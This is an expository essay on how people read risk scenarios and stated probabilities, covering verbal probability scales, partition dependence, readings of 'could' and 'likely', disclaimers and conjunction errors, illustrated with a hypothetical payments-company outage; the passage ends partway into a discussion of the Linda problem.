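# How people read risk scenarios and stated probabilities

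## Scenarios, probabilities and the forms between them

In a risk disclosure, an organisation tells readers about a harm that may occur. It can describe how the harm could happen, give a number for its likelihood, or do both. Drug makers list side effects with their frequencies. Companies that sell shares describe lawsuits and market crashes, mostly without numbers. AI developers publish threat scenarios, which describe how an actor or an AI system could cause a specified harm. Psychologists and regulators study how people read these disclosures because a story and a percentage about the same danger can leave readers with different beliefs about it.

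The word "scenario" came to planning from film and theatre, where it means a sketch of a plot. The U.S. Climate Change Science Program's *Global-Change Scenarios* traces this use to crisis exercises developed mainly at the Rand Corporation, an American research institute, in the 1940s and 1950s. The oil company Shell later brought the method into business planning. These planners mostly left probabilities out of their scenarios.

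Engineers who analysed nuclear reactors added probabilities to scenarios. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, define a risk as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Each answer is a triplet of scenario, probability and damage, and the risk is the whole set of triplets. Without the probabilities, the set contains only pairs of scenario and damage. Kaplan and Garrick call this a hazard, meaning a source of danger, and use "risk" only for the set with probabilities.

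Other authors use the words differently. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, recalls that the Society for Risk Analysis appointed a committee to define "risk". The committee worked for four years, gave up, and advised each author to pick a definition and explain it.

### One outage, written seven ways

Over the next twelve months, a hypothetical payments company has a 2% chance of at least one outage that costs €10 million or more. The table shows how its annual report could state this risk.

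| Form | The outage in that form | What the reader gains or loses |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility claim | "A serious outage could occur." | Learns that the event is not impossible. Gets no cause, size, period or likelihood. |
| Unweighted scenario | "A power failure stops our main data centre. The backup generator does not start, payments halt for two days, and we lose €10 million." | Gains a cause, a sequence and a size. Still has no likelihood. |
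| Worst case | "Every site fails for a month and we lose €400 million." | Sees the far end of the range. Loses the €10 million event, and has no likelihood for either. |
| Forecast | "We expect no major outage next year." | Gains the most likely outcome. Loses the risk altogether. |
| Verbal probability | "An outage costing €10 million or more is very unlikely next year." | Gains a rough likelihood, whose width depends on who reads it. |
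| Stated probability | "The chance of an outage costing €10 million or more in the next twelve months is 2%." | Gains a number for a defined event and period. Loses the cause and the course of events. |
| Weighted scenario | "In 2 years out of 100, an outage would cost us €10 million or more. For example, a power failure stops our main data centre..." | Has both the number and a story. May attach the number to the wrong one. |

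A claim that something "could" happen rules out only a probability of zero, so it fits a 2% risk and a 90% risk equally well. Ha-Duong (2006), in *Scenarios, probability and possible futures*, suggests giving possibility its own number, which sets an upper limit on the probability. An outage with a possibility level of 0.05 would then have a probability of at most 5%, and perhaps far less. A company that trusts only its upper estimate could honestly state the risk this way.

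A scenario goes further than "could" because its parts have to fit together. The IPCC (2007), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines a scenario as a coherent, internally consistent and plausible description of a possible future, and adds that scenarios come "without ascribed likelihoods". But the U.S. Climate Change Science Program points out that any serious use of a scenario in planning presumes that someone thought the situation likely enough to deserve attention. The reader isn't told that minimum likelihood, which may have been one in ten or one in a million.

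A worst case is a scenario chosen for its severity. In *Risk Assessment*, Haugen and Rausand distinguish two kinds that are often called by that name. Their worst-case accident scenario has the most severe consequence that is physically possible, regardless of likelihood. Their worst *credible* scenario is the most severe one that an analyst finds plausible. Calling a scenario "credible" is a judgement about its probability without a stated number, and two analysts may use very different thresholds.

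Forecasts select for likelihood instead. According to the IPCC Data Distribution Centre's *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, a projection becomes a forecast once someone brands it "most likely". For rare harms this is an awkward form. The most likely result for the payments company is a year without a major outage, so a perfectly sound forecast leaves the 2% risk out. (Usage varies. Ha-Duong reserves "forecast" for futures that come with a probability distribution, and a forecast of that kind would keep the 2%.)

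Verbal probabilities express likelihood in words. Paté-Cornell, who writes on quantitative risk analysis, observes that qualitative assessments generally end in adjectives, such as a "small" risk. Some institutions publish scales that tie the words to numbers, but the scales differ. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) compares several. On the IPCC's scale, "very unlikely" means below 10%, which covers the outage. On the US National Intelligence Council's scale, it means 5 to 20%, so an analyst there would have to call the outage "remote" instead.

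### What a percentage counts

A stated probability needs a defined event and period, so TU Delft's engineering textbook chapter *Definition of Risk* gives probabilities per unit of time, usually per year. The probability depends on the length of the period. If an event has an independent 2% chance of happening each year, the chance that it happens at least once in ten years is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%.

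A percentage is also unclear without its reference class, the set of cases it is a percentage of. The company's 2% is a share of years, but a hurried reader might take it as a share of outages and think that 2 in every 100 outages cost €10 million or more. With five independent outages a year, that reading implies a nearly 10% chance of at least one such outage each year, about five times the true figure.

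Next year will happen only once, so nobody can count how often the outage occurs in it. Kaplan distinguishes a frequency, which applies to situations that repeat, from a probability, which expresses confidence about a single case such as a mission to Mars. When a rate exists but nobody has measured it, the analyst can combine the two by spreading probability over the values the rate might have. Kaplan and Garrick give the probability of a single event a fixed meaning by using a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. On their method, a 2% chance of the outage means you are as confident that it will happen as you would be that a blind draw will produce a coupon numbered 20 or lower.

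Multiplying the probability by the loss compresses them into one number but hides how large the loss could be. A 2% chance of losing €10 million gives an expected loss of €200,000 a year (more, since some outages cost more than €10 million). A 20% chance of losing €1 million gives the same €200,000, but a company that could easily absorb the smaller loss might not survive the larger one. Kaplan and Garrick reject defining risk as "probability times consequence" for this reason.

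A weighted scenario combines a story with a number, which can be a probability or a place in the range of outcomes, as in "1 year in 50 is worse than this". The IPCC's *Definitions and Role of Scenarios* records an argument that a range of projections with probabilities attached needs a new name, intermediate between scenario and forecast. Regulators have tested forms of this kind on consumers for the standard documents that accompany European retail investments. A weighted scenario can be accurate and still be misread. In the table's last row, the 2% covers every outage that costs €10 million or more, and the power failure is one example among many. A reader could wrongly conclude that the power failure itself has a 2% chance.

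### One story, or a class of them

The probability of the power failure in the story depends on how much of the story has to come true. Suppose the chance that a power failure is the company's first serious disruption of the year is 3%. The chance that it also happens in December is 0.25%, if all months are equally likely, and the chance that it happens on a Friday in December is about 0.036%. If the backup generator fails one time in ten, the chance of all this happening and the generator failing is about 1 in 28,000. Each further detail, such as the hour, the engineer on call or the size of the loss, lowers the probability again, so the full story has a probability close to zero.

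Ha-Duong quotes one reason that Adam Kahane, a scenario planner at Shell, gave for not assigning probabilities to scenarios. A story can vary in so many ways that each version has "only an infinitesimal probability" of coming true.

That would make scenarios useless for risk analysis if anyone meant them literally, so each has to stand for a class of similar events. Kaplan and Garrick make this explicit with the entry "pipe break" in a reactor study, which covers breaks of many kinds and sizes, each with slightly different damage. Haugen and Rausand call a scenario that represents such a class a reference accident scenario. Once the class is defined, it can be given a probability. Parson (2008), in *Useful Global-Change Scenarios*, makes a similar point about climate. He accepts that probabilities are intractable for complex or qualitative scenarios but considers them feasible for the ranges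 of emissions that a set of scenarios spans.

Most published scenarios do not define the class of events they represent. The sentence about the failed generator might stand for all power failures, all two-day outages, or anything that costs €10 million. These classes have different probabilities, so a reader must guess which one the author meant before estimating the scenario's likelihood.

### When a set of scenarios adds up

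Scenarios usually come in groups, most often of three or four. The method does not guarantee that a group covers every possible future or that only one of its scenarios will come true, although it is natural to read the group that way.

A set of scenarios can commit its writers to very little. The IPCC published emissions scenarios in 2000 without assigning them probabilities or naming any of them a best guess. Climate models then used them to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8 °C over the century. Parson complains that scenario teams in this field would not answer even simple questions, such as whether emissions are more likely to lie in the middle of the scenarios' range than at its ends, or how likely they are to fall outside it. The teams instead described their scenarios as "all plausible" or "equally sound".

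A set does yield a total probability of harm when it meets two conditions. Its scenarios must exclude one another, and together they must cover every outcome. Then

P(harm) = Σ P(scenario) × P(harm | scenario)

The last term is a conditional probability, the chance of harm given that the scenario happens. The sum is valid because the probabilities of events that cannot both occur add together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* lists this rule among the axioms of probability.

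For the payments company, sort every possible year by its first serious disruption.

| First serious disruption of the year | P(scenario) | P(loss of €10 million or more, given the scenario) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed software update | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Power failure | 3% | 30% | 0.9% |
| Anything else | 6% | 10% | 0.6% |
| None | 81% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 2.0% |

The word "first" keeps the rows from overlapping, so a year with both a failed update and a power failure counts only once. If the rows were "a power failure happened" and "an update failed", that year would be counted twice. The "anything else" row makes the list complete; without it, the total drops to 1.4%. Kaplan and Garrick recommend such a residual category in reply to critics who worried about accidents that the analysts in a reactor study had not thought of. They concede that it looks like a logical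 trick, but argue that it replaces an unanswerable worry with a question about evidence, namely what probability the unlisted scenarios should have, given that none of them has happened yet.

The table also shows how publishing one column alone can mislead readers. "If the power fails, there is a 30% chance of losing €10 million" is true and alarming, but without the 3% chance of a power failure, readers can't tell that this route adds less than one percentage point to the overall chance of that loss.

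### Measuring what readers take away

Researchers find out how people interpret a risk statement in four main ways.

The information in a document determines the correct answer to a comprehension question. *Uncertain About Uncertainty* (Padilla, Powell and colleagues, 2021) describes a test in which gynaecologists were told that 1% of women have breast cancer, that mammograms are 90% accurate and that false positives occur 9% of the time. About 79% of them got a question about a patient's odds wrong. In its usual form, the question is how likely a woman is to have cancer after a positive result, which can be answered by counting people. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer and 9 of those test positive, as do about 89 of the 990 without cancer. So 9 of the 98 women who test positive have cancer, or about 9%. After learning to convert percentages to counts in this way, 87% of the gynaecologists answered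 correctly.

An elicited probability is a number that a reader gives when asked. Ho and colleagues analysed answers from people who had read eight sentences from an IPCC report and had access to the IPCC's table matching probability phrases to numerical ranges. The readers gave their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability each phrase meant. Only 27% of best estimates in the British sample and 25% in the Australian sample fell within the table's ranges.

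Felt risk is the level of worry or seriousness a reader reports on a scale, for example from "not at all worried" to "extremely worried". Such an answer can't be marked right or wrong against the figures in the document.

Padilla and colleagues tested how people use forecasts to make decisions. Participants decided whether to send aid to alpaca farmers in Peru before a freezing night, a task based on a real problem. They saw the temperature forecast as a plot of dots, each representing an equal share of the probability, and some also learned how confident the forecaster was. People chose more cautiously when the forecaster was less confident.

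These measures can disagree, and none of them is the one true reading. The alpaca choices changed with the forecaster's confidence as well as with the dots, so a cautious choice alone does not reveal what probability a person had in mind. In Ho and colleagues' study, a reader could presumably have looked up "very unlikely", reported correctly that it means below 10%, and still given 15% as a best estimate. Two managers at the payments company could also score the same on comprehension but opposite on both felt risk and choice. Both answer "2%" when asked. One is hardly worried but pays €300,000 for insurance because a €10 million loss would close her division. The other is very worried but buys no insurance because his budget is spent.

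Unweighted scenarios raise a further difficulty, because the correct answer to "how likely is this?" is that the document gives no likelihood. A questionnaire that accepts only percentages does not allow that answer. The numbers it collects instead measure the implied weight, the likelihood that readers supply for themselves when the author gives none. A reader of the generator story who writes 40% has added something that is not on the page, and so has one who writes 2%, even if the company's own analysts would give the same figure for all outages of that size.

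## What readers assume when a scenario has no probability

A manager who reads the story of the failed generator and has to decide how much insurance to buy must judge, at least implicitly, how likely such a failure is. Psychologists have studied several ways people make such judgments, mostly using questions about weather, building costs and battery life rather than published risk scenarios. Applying their results to risk disclosures is therefore an inference, and it is safer for some results than for others.

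### Equal weights for whatever is on the list

Someone who knows nothing about the ten candidates in a competition may give each a 1 in 10 chance of winning. Psychologists call this starting point an ignorance prior. It depends on how the person divides up the possibilities, which can change with the wording.

Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich showed this in 2003 with pairs of questions about the same event. One version asked for the probability that Sunday would be hotter than every other day next week, which suggests two possibilities, that Sunday is the hottest day or that it isn't. The other asked for the probability that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven. *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) reports that across three such pairs in the 2003 study, 49% of the people who read the many-way version answered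 1/n, where n is the number of possibilities, compared with 19% of those who read the two-way version. This effect is called partition dependence.

Lists of outcomes have the same effect. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found that when an analyst lists a set of events and asks for the probability of each, the answers drift towards equal shares. They suspect that people start from 1/n for every event and then adjust too little for what they know. Clemen and Ulu (2008), in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, model a judgement of this kind as a mixture of the evidence and the equal shares. A simple version is

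judged probability = (1 − w) × P + w × 1/n

where P is the probability that the evidence supports and w, between 0 and 1, is the pull of equal weights.

Suppose the payments company lists three outcomes for next year: no loss, a loss of €1 million and a loss of €10 million. Their true probabilities are 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, so the expected loss is 0.08 × €1 million + 0.02 × €10 million, or €0.28 million. A reader who assumes the three outcomes are equally likely gets €3.67 million. Now suppose the company splits the worst outcome into two cases, a power failure and a failed software update, each costing €10 million. The risk is the same, but a reader who assumes the four outcomes are equally likely gets €5.25 million.

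| How the reader weighs the outcomes | Expected loss, three outcomes listed | Expected loss, worst outcome listed as two cases |
|---|---|---|
| True probabilities (w = 0) | €0.28 million | €0.28 million |
| Slight pull towards equal weights (w = 0.2) | €0.96 million | €1.27 million |
| Equal weights (w = 1) | €3.67 million | €5.25 million |

The value of 0.2 is only an illustration, but even that value more than triples the expected loss. It raises the judged probability of a €10 million loss from 2% to 8.3%, or to 11.6% when the company lists two such cases. Equal weights inflate the judged probability of rare outcomes most, and the rare outcomes in a risk disclosure are usually the expensive ones.

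Real readers fall between these rows. Ding and Feldman repeated most of the 2003 experiments with 603 Americans, using a plan that reviewers had approved in advance. The median probability that Sunday would be the hottest day was about 24% with the two-way wording and 15% with the seven-way wording. In another task, people read an excerpt from a job applicant's recommendation letter and judged the chance of success. The median was 70% when the question suggested two possibilities and 50% when it suggested ten. Most effects were smaller than in 2003, and they found no clear difference on a business question with 30 possibilities.

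The replication also found no effect on choices. Participants could take $10 for certain or receive $50 if IBM's share price rose more that day than any other in the Dow Jones index. In 2003, 23% of people took the gamble with the two-way wording and 11% with the many-way wording. In the replication, the figures were 21% and 24%. Ding and Feldman call the replication mostly successful, while FORRT's *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the outcome as "mixed". The wording seems to have a real but moderate effect on the probabilities people state, and it is doubtful that it affects what they do.

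The answers also suggest that people divide up the possibilities in their own way when the topic gives them an obvious way to do it. Even with the two-way wording of the Sunday question, only 19% answered close to 50%, while 34% answered close to one seventh, presumably because everyone knows a week has seven days. A story about a data centre has no such familiar count, so the reader has only the document's list or, with a single scenario, the choice between "it happens" and "it doesn't". That two-way choice could move her estimate towards 50%, though nobody in these experiments read a story of that kind.

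Fox and Clemen found less of the drift among people who knew more about the subject, but they still found it among top experts in decision analysis. It also persists when money is at stake. In *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field*, Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues (2013) looked for partition dependence in market prices. According to Caltech's *Psychology Influences Markets*, they found it in laboratory markets, markets among traders at large financial institutions, and nine years of horse-racing data. *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two studies in which people gave a range instead of a single number. The lower and upper limits they gave also depended on the division, even though a person who knows nothing could answer "between 0 and 100%".

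### The middle scenario as the forecast

Many publishers present a low, a middle and a high scenario. Because such a set looks like a range with a best estimate in the centre, readers may assume the publisher expects the middle scenario. The closest evidence comes from studies of numerical ranges.

Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (2015), in *At Home on the Range?*, ran three studies of how people picture the likelihood of the values inside a range. People differed considerably, and those with higher numeracy more often pictured a roughly normal, bell-shaped distribution, with the middle values most likely. Adding a best estimate to the range also made this picture more common, and simple graphs brought people's readings closer together. Whether the range was of outcomes or of probabilities made little difference. If the same holds for scenarios, a publisher who calls one of three scenarios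 "central" cues readers to treat it as the forecast, even if a note elsewhere says none is more likely than the others.

When a range has no stated distribution, people's existing beliefs also affect which values they consider likely. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* (van der Bles and colleagues, 2019) reports that Dieckmann and colleagues also asked people about a range for the predicted rise in global temperature. People who were more accepting of climate change tended to picture a bell curve or consider the higher values more likely, while those who were less accepting tended to treat all values as equally likely or favour the lower ones.

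Rinne and Mazzocco (2013), in *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, measured these mental curves more directly. They told 200 students, for example, that a town averaged 30 inches of rain a year and that rainfall in any given year had a 95% chance of being within 12 inches of that average. The students then estimated the chance that next year's rainfall would be within 3, 6 and 9 inches of the average. The chance for 3 inches is about 38% if rainfall follows a bell curve, and about 24% (95% × 3/12) if it is equally likely to land anywhere in the range. More students gave estimates that implied flat or overly wide curves when the range covered 95% of years than when it covered a moderate share, such as 75%.

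The more numerate students were more accurate overall but also more inclined to flat curves, which is hard to reconcile with Dieckmann and colleagues' result. One reason may be that the students had only 15 to 20 seconds per estimate, and shrinking 95% in proportion to the range is the quickest calculation for someone good at arithmetic. High numeracy doesn't guarantee that people will interpret a range the same way.

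A bell curve suits annual rainfall but fits rare losses poorly, because the middle item on a list of losses may not be the most likely one. On the payments company's list, the middle outcome is a loss of €1 million, but by far the most likely is no loss. A reader who takes the middle outcome as the forecast expects to lose more than three times the true average of €0.28 million, and may still overlook the possible €10 million loss.

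Calling the middle scenario "most likely" creates a further problem, because people barely distinguish that phrase from "likely". In *What is a "likely" amount?*, Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre (2022) showed participants a probability curve for the cost of a Norwegian road and asked them to complete a sentence that began either "Likely costs will be between..." or "Most likely costs will be between...". The two groups gave ranges of almost the same width, about £45 million, and assigned them similar probabilities. In a later task with the same kind of curve, 79% of participants said that costs between 100 and 110 million were likely, although that range had a probability of only 16%. Few said the same of a section at either end of the curve that also had a probability of 16%. On official scales, "likely" means a probability above 55% or 60%, but people apparently use it for typical values.

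### "Can" and "could"

In ordinary talk about risk, people rarely mention probability. In his prize lecture *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025* (2025), the psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen describes a study of how people explain why mountain climbing or drinking is risky. They always mentioned how bad the harm was, but mentioned how likely or frequent it was in fewer than 15% of cases. Instead they used the word "can", saying for example that you can fall and be killed.

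Teigen and his colleagues showed participants how long a sample of computer batteries had lasted, from 1.5 to 3.5 hours, and asked them to complete sentences such as "The battery can last for ... hours". For "can" and "possible", participants tended to choose the longest times, which only a few batteries had reached. In a classroom version, Teigen described a lottery of 1,000 tickets with ten prizes of $100 and one of $1,000. When asked what it was "possible" to win, 80% of the students wrote $1,000, and they gave the same answer when asked what it was "almost impossible" to win.

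Listeners who don't see the data from which a speaker chose an outcome may think it more probable than the speaker did. *People prefer to predict middle, most likely quantitative outcomes (not extreme ones)* (Juanchich, Sirota and Teigen, 2023) describes several studies of this, including one by Teigen and Petra Filkuková from 2013. The same people chose an extreme, improbable outcome when they made a prediction, then considered it far more probable when they judged the prediction. In one study, participants said a sea-level rise of 45 cm was "possible" after seeing that it made up 10% of the distribution, but later put its chance at 50%.

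Similarly, a company that writes "an outage could cost us €10 million" may be giving the top of its range, while an investor reads the figure as having close to an even chance. Juanchich and colleagues report that people choose the high or low extreme depending on the listener. Participants who advised someone renting out a flat named the highest rent it could fetch, and those who advised a would-be tenant named the lowest. Writers of risk disclosures presumably tend towards the highest cost.

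Juanchich and colleagues found little support for the explanation that speakers and listeners both understand an extreme value as a limit. On that reading, "can last 3.5 hours" means "can last up to 3.5 hours", and a high probability is correct. Only a minority of participants read predictions as limits, and those who did gave no higher probabilities than the others. Poor numeracy does not explain the preference for extremes either, since an earlier study found that preference at all levels of numeracy.

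The same paper also found limits to the effect. In the first of its eight experiments, 114 British residents looked at bar charts of how long batteries lasted and how much jeans shrank, and chose both the probability phrase and the outcome themselves. Only 15% of the sentences named an extreme outcome. Most named the middle value, which was also the most frequent. People also preferred the middle value in follow-up experiments with lists of answers and lopsided distributions. They judged middle and extreme predictions equally correct, but considered the middle ones more useful and the extreme ones more interesting.

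So the preference for extremes appears only with particular words. This offers limited reassurance about risk disclosures, because "could" is very common in them and the sentences in the first experiment began with "It is...", which left no room for "can". The experimenters also had to discard more than a quarter of the sentences because they made no sense. People still overestimated the probability of whatever they had predicted, including the middle values, so overestimation seems to be the more general result.

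### The worst case, and the higher of two figures

Readers sometimes find two figures for the same risk. Suppose one consultant puts the chance of a €10 million outage at 2% and another at 10%. A reader who trusts them equally would settle on 6%, while one who gives the higher figure twice the weight would settle on about 7.3%.

Some evidence suggests that people given a range lean towards the higher figure. *Effects of communicating uncertainty descriptions in hazard identification, risk characterization* summarises experiments by Branden Johnson and Paul Slovic in which people regarded the upper limit of a range as the most reliable estimate, and cites a study by the economist Kip Viscusi in support. Johnson and Slovic also found that people saw more risk when given a range than when given a single figure. But another group of researchers got mixed results, and yet another noted that lay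 people largely ignore or misunderstand such ranges.

Johnson found that people often blamed uncertainty in risk estimates on the experts' self-interest or incompetence. A reader who thinks a company wants its risk to look small has reason to trust its upper estimate most. If this suspicion explains the extra weight readers give to the higher figure, that extra weight should shrink when the source has no stake in the answer, which would be worth testing.

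The European Food Safety Authority warns in its *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (2019) that a substantial minority of people will focus on values near the ends of any range they see. Some studies in its review found that people read the same probability phrase as a lower probability when the event was severe, but another found the opposite.

Most of this research concerns estimates of a single quantity. Scenarios without probabilities give readers a worse outcome to focus on but no higher estimate to favour, so the research is only weak evidence of how people read them. A reader may also focus on the worst case without thinking it likely. A firm that could not survive a month without payments has good reason to plan for a month-long outage even at a probability of one in a thousand, so its spending on generators would not show how likely it thinks the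 outage is.

### From "worth mentioning" to "likely"

A careful reader might also reason her way to a higher probability. Teigen and colleagues explain the everyday use of "likely" with the conversational principles of the philosopher Paul Grice, according to which a message should contain the right amount of information. An estimate that a road will cost between nothing and £200 million is very probably true, but it tells nobody anything. Applied to risk scenarios, the same principle supports this argument:

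1. The writer could have described many harms and chose this one.
2. A cooperative writer mentions only what matters to the reader.
3. A harm matters to the reader only if it is likely enough.
4. The writer knows roughly how likely it is.
5. So this harm is likely enough to matter.

The first premise is nearly always true, since no document could describe every possible harm. The second holds for a colleague who stops you to warn you about the generator, but it is less certain for a company that lists risks because a regulator requires it or because its lawyers fear a lawsuit over an omission. The fourth is false whenever the writer left out the probability because nobody could estimate it.

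The third premise is the weakest, because a severe risk can matter even when it is unlikely. Suppose a reader cares about any risk with an expected loss of at least €200,000. A €10 million outage then matters if its probability is at least 2%, but a €400 million outage matters at only 0.05%. The worse the scenario, the less its inclusion implies about its likelihood. A reader who forgets this takes the presence of a catastrophe in a company report as a sign that it is fairly likely.

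Even if all the premises are true, the argument establishes only a minimum probability. It can justify ruling out one chance in a billion for an ordinary business risk, but it doesn't explain the estimates near 50% in the studies of "possible".

### What "not a prediction" cancels

Speakers can withdraw this kind of suggestion without contradicting themselves. Someone who says "Some of the guests have left" suggests that others remain, but can then add "in fact, all of them have". Publishers of scenarios try something similar with phrases such as "not a prediction" or "for illustration only".

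"Not a prediction" means that the publisher does not expect the scenario to happen. This corrects readers who take the middle scenario for a forecast, but it does not rebut the conversational argument, whose conclusion was only that the harm is likely enough to matter. An outage with a 2% chance of happening still matters, even though no one is predicting it. To address the argument's third premise, a disclaimer would have to give the reason for including the scenario, such as "We chose this case because it would be severe. We have not estimated how likely it is."

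Even with that wording, readers who see three outcomes and no probabilities might still weight them equally. An older explanation held that people overrate listed events because they take the list as a hint from the experimenter about what deserves attention. Fox and Clemen concluded that this explanation, together with two others, could not fully account for partition dependence. If they are right, a disclaimer telling readers not to take the list as a hint would only partly reduce the tendency toward equal weights.

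Some findings on related phrases suggest that a disclaimer such as "not a prediction" could change the tone of a statement more than the probability people infer from it. Teigen told participants that one forecaster had called an oil price of $20 "possible" and another had called it "not quite certain". Two thirds thought the second forecaster had the higher probability in mind. But when a different group learned that the price had reached $20, two thirds said the first forecaster had been more right. The negative phrase had made people focus on the chance that the event would not happen, even though it implied a higher probability. "Not a prediction" is also a negative phrase and might have the same effect.

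A qualifier can have the opposite of its intended effect. In another study that Teigen describes, people found a plain statement such as "Jack has two cars" more believable than the same statement with "it is certain that" in front. He suggests that mentioning certainty hints at a dispute. Likewise, if a publisher says that a scenario is not a prediction, readers who had never thought of it as one may start to wonder. If the publisher replaces the disclaimer with "unlikely", readers may ignore the scenario. Marie Juanchich and her colleagues found that people tend to disregard low-probability events described that way, and Teigen recommends calling them "low probability" instead.

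Where the information appears probably matters too. The European Food Safety Authority describes a study by Sonia Savelli and Susan Joslyn in which people read temperature ranges with their probabilities. People tended to focus on one end of the range when the probability was in a separate key. They did this much less when the range and the probability appeared together in the text. A disclaimer in the opening pages of a long document is likewise separated from the scenarios it applies to.

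None of these experiments tested a disclaimer on a scenario. A direct test would give three groups the same story, the first with no disclaimer, the second with "not a prediction", and the third with the reason for including the story. Participants would say whether the company expects the outage and how likely the outage is, with "the document does not say" as a possible answer. If the argument above is right, "not a prediction" should reduce the number of people who think the company expects an outage but have little effect on the probabilities they give.

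## How detailed stories compete with frequencies and probabilities

A writer who wants readers to take the failed generator seriously will usually add detail, such as the storm that cut the power or the fuel filter that nobody had changed. These additions explain how the outage could happen, and they can make it seem more likely. Yet, as with the power failure on a Friday in December, added detail can never raise a story's actual probability. For any two events A and B,

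P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A) ≤ P(A)

where P(B | A), the conditional probability of B given A, is never more than 1.

The probability of a chain of events falls quickly as steps are added. In a five-step attack on the payments company, the attacker might trick an employee into revealing a password, enter the network, reach the payment system, shut it down and keep it down for two days. If each step has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have succeeded, the whole chain has a probability of 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. A sixth step with the same chance, such as a newspaper breaking the news before the company does, lowers it to 0.12. Any added detail lowers the probability unless it is certain to accompany the rest. A reader who sees that each step is likely might put the five-step attack at 70%, about four times too high.

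People can make the opposite mistake, underestimating the risk, when a harm has many unlikely causes. Suppose the payment system has twenty parts, each with an independent 1% chance of a serious fault next year. The chance of at least one serious fault is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, slightly more than the chance of the five-step attack. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, warn that people who judge probabilities by constructing scenarios will think the attack more likely. The attack follows a single path of likely steps, while a serious fault could arise in any of twenty parts, each of which seems too unlikely to fail to be worth considering.

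### Forecasts with a cause attached

A conjunction error is judging a combination of events to be more likely than one of those events alone. To see whether scenarios about the future produce this error, Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students in April 1982 to estimate the chances of several events in 1983, on a scale from less than 0.01% to 50% or more. Half judged the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that drowns more than 1,000 people, and the other half judged the chance of an earthquake in California that causes a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people.

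Three months later, the two psychologists ran a similar test at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Their 115 participants were mostly professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, while others estimated the chance of both a suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland that year. Another pair of questions was about American oil consumption.

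| Outcome alone | Average estimate | Outcome with an added event | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | 2.2% | A California earthquake causes a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people | 3.1% |
| The US and the Soviet Union suspend relations | 0.14% | The Soviet Union invades Poland, and the two countries suspend relations | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption drops by 30% | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and US oil consumption drops by 30% | 0.36% |

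The averages are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers. The longer description in each pair got the higher estimate, more than three times as high for the break in relations. Professional forecasting experience evidently did not prevent the error.

Nobody judged both versions, so no one gave contradictory answers, and the results do not show which group was further from the truth. Tversky and Kahneman allow that forecasters who read about Poland may have given too high a figure, and that the others may have given too low a figure because they overlooked one way relations could break down. Similarly, if investors reading a risk disclosure tend to forget that backup generators fail, the generator story could bring their estimates closer to the 2% risk, but it would mislead investors who had already taken such failures into account.

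Tversky and Kahneman also point out that they designed their problems to produce conjunction errors. The experiments therefore show that mentioning a cause can raise an estimate, but they don't show how often this happens when people read ordinary forecasts.

### Imagination, availability and causes

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can recall or imagine examples of it. Psychologists call this the availability heuristic, and it can make a narrow category seem more common than a broader one that contains it. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, students had a minute to list seven-letter words of a given form. They produced 6.4 words on average when the words had to end in "ing", but 2.9 when the sixth letter had to be "n", even though every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" as its sixth letter. Other students estimated how many such words four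 pages of a novel would contain. The median estimates were 13.4 for words ending in "ing" and 4.7 for words with "n" as the sixth letter.

"An outage costing €10 million or more", like the category of words with "n" in sixth place, is broad and gives a reader little to search for. A generator that won't start is easy to picture. On this account, the story raises the estimate by describing a cause the reader might not have imagined. It should make less difference when the reader would have thought of the cause anyway, which is how Tversky and Kahneman explain the oil result. A large fall in oil consumption brings a price rise to mind even if nobody mentions one.

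Availability is only part of the explanation, because the link between the events also matters. Tversky and Kahneman told 115 students about Mr F., a man chosen at random for a health survey of men in British Columbia. Asked which was more probable, 58% chose "has had one or more heart attacks and is over 55" over "has had one or more heart attacks". When the statement about age referred to a different man, Mr G., the error rate fell to 29%. Both versions mentioned the same two facts, but age helps to explain a heart attack only if both facts are about the same person.

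One reason may be that people naturally ask how likely an effect is once its cause has occurred. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that this conditional probability raises people's estimates of how likely the cause and effect are to occur together. For the payments company's power failure, the conditional probability was 30%, while the probability of both events was 0.9%. A reader who imagines the power failure and then considers its effects is already thinking about the conditional probability.

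Adding a motive can also make an event seem more likely. In another experiment, students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked several possible findings by likelihood. In one group, 23% ranked "killed one of his employees" above drug addiction. In a second group, whose version added that he did it to stop the employee from talking to the police, 50% did so, even though the change excluded killings for revenge, self-defence or any other motive. In problems like this one, a motive or cause raised the judged probability when it explained the event well, seemed fairly likely by itself and was not obvious beforehand, and skilled scenario writers look for much the same qualities.

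### How much of the error comes from wording

Critics have objected that people in these experiments understood the questions differently from the psychologists who wrote them. Most of the argument is about Linda, an imaginary woman of 31 who studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Of 142 students, 85% judged "a bank teller and active in the feminist movement" more probable than "a bank teller".

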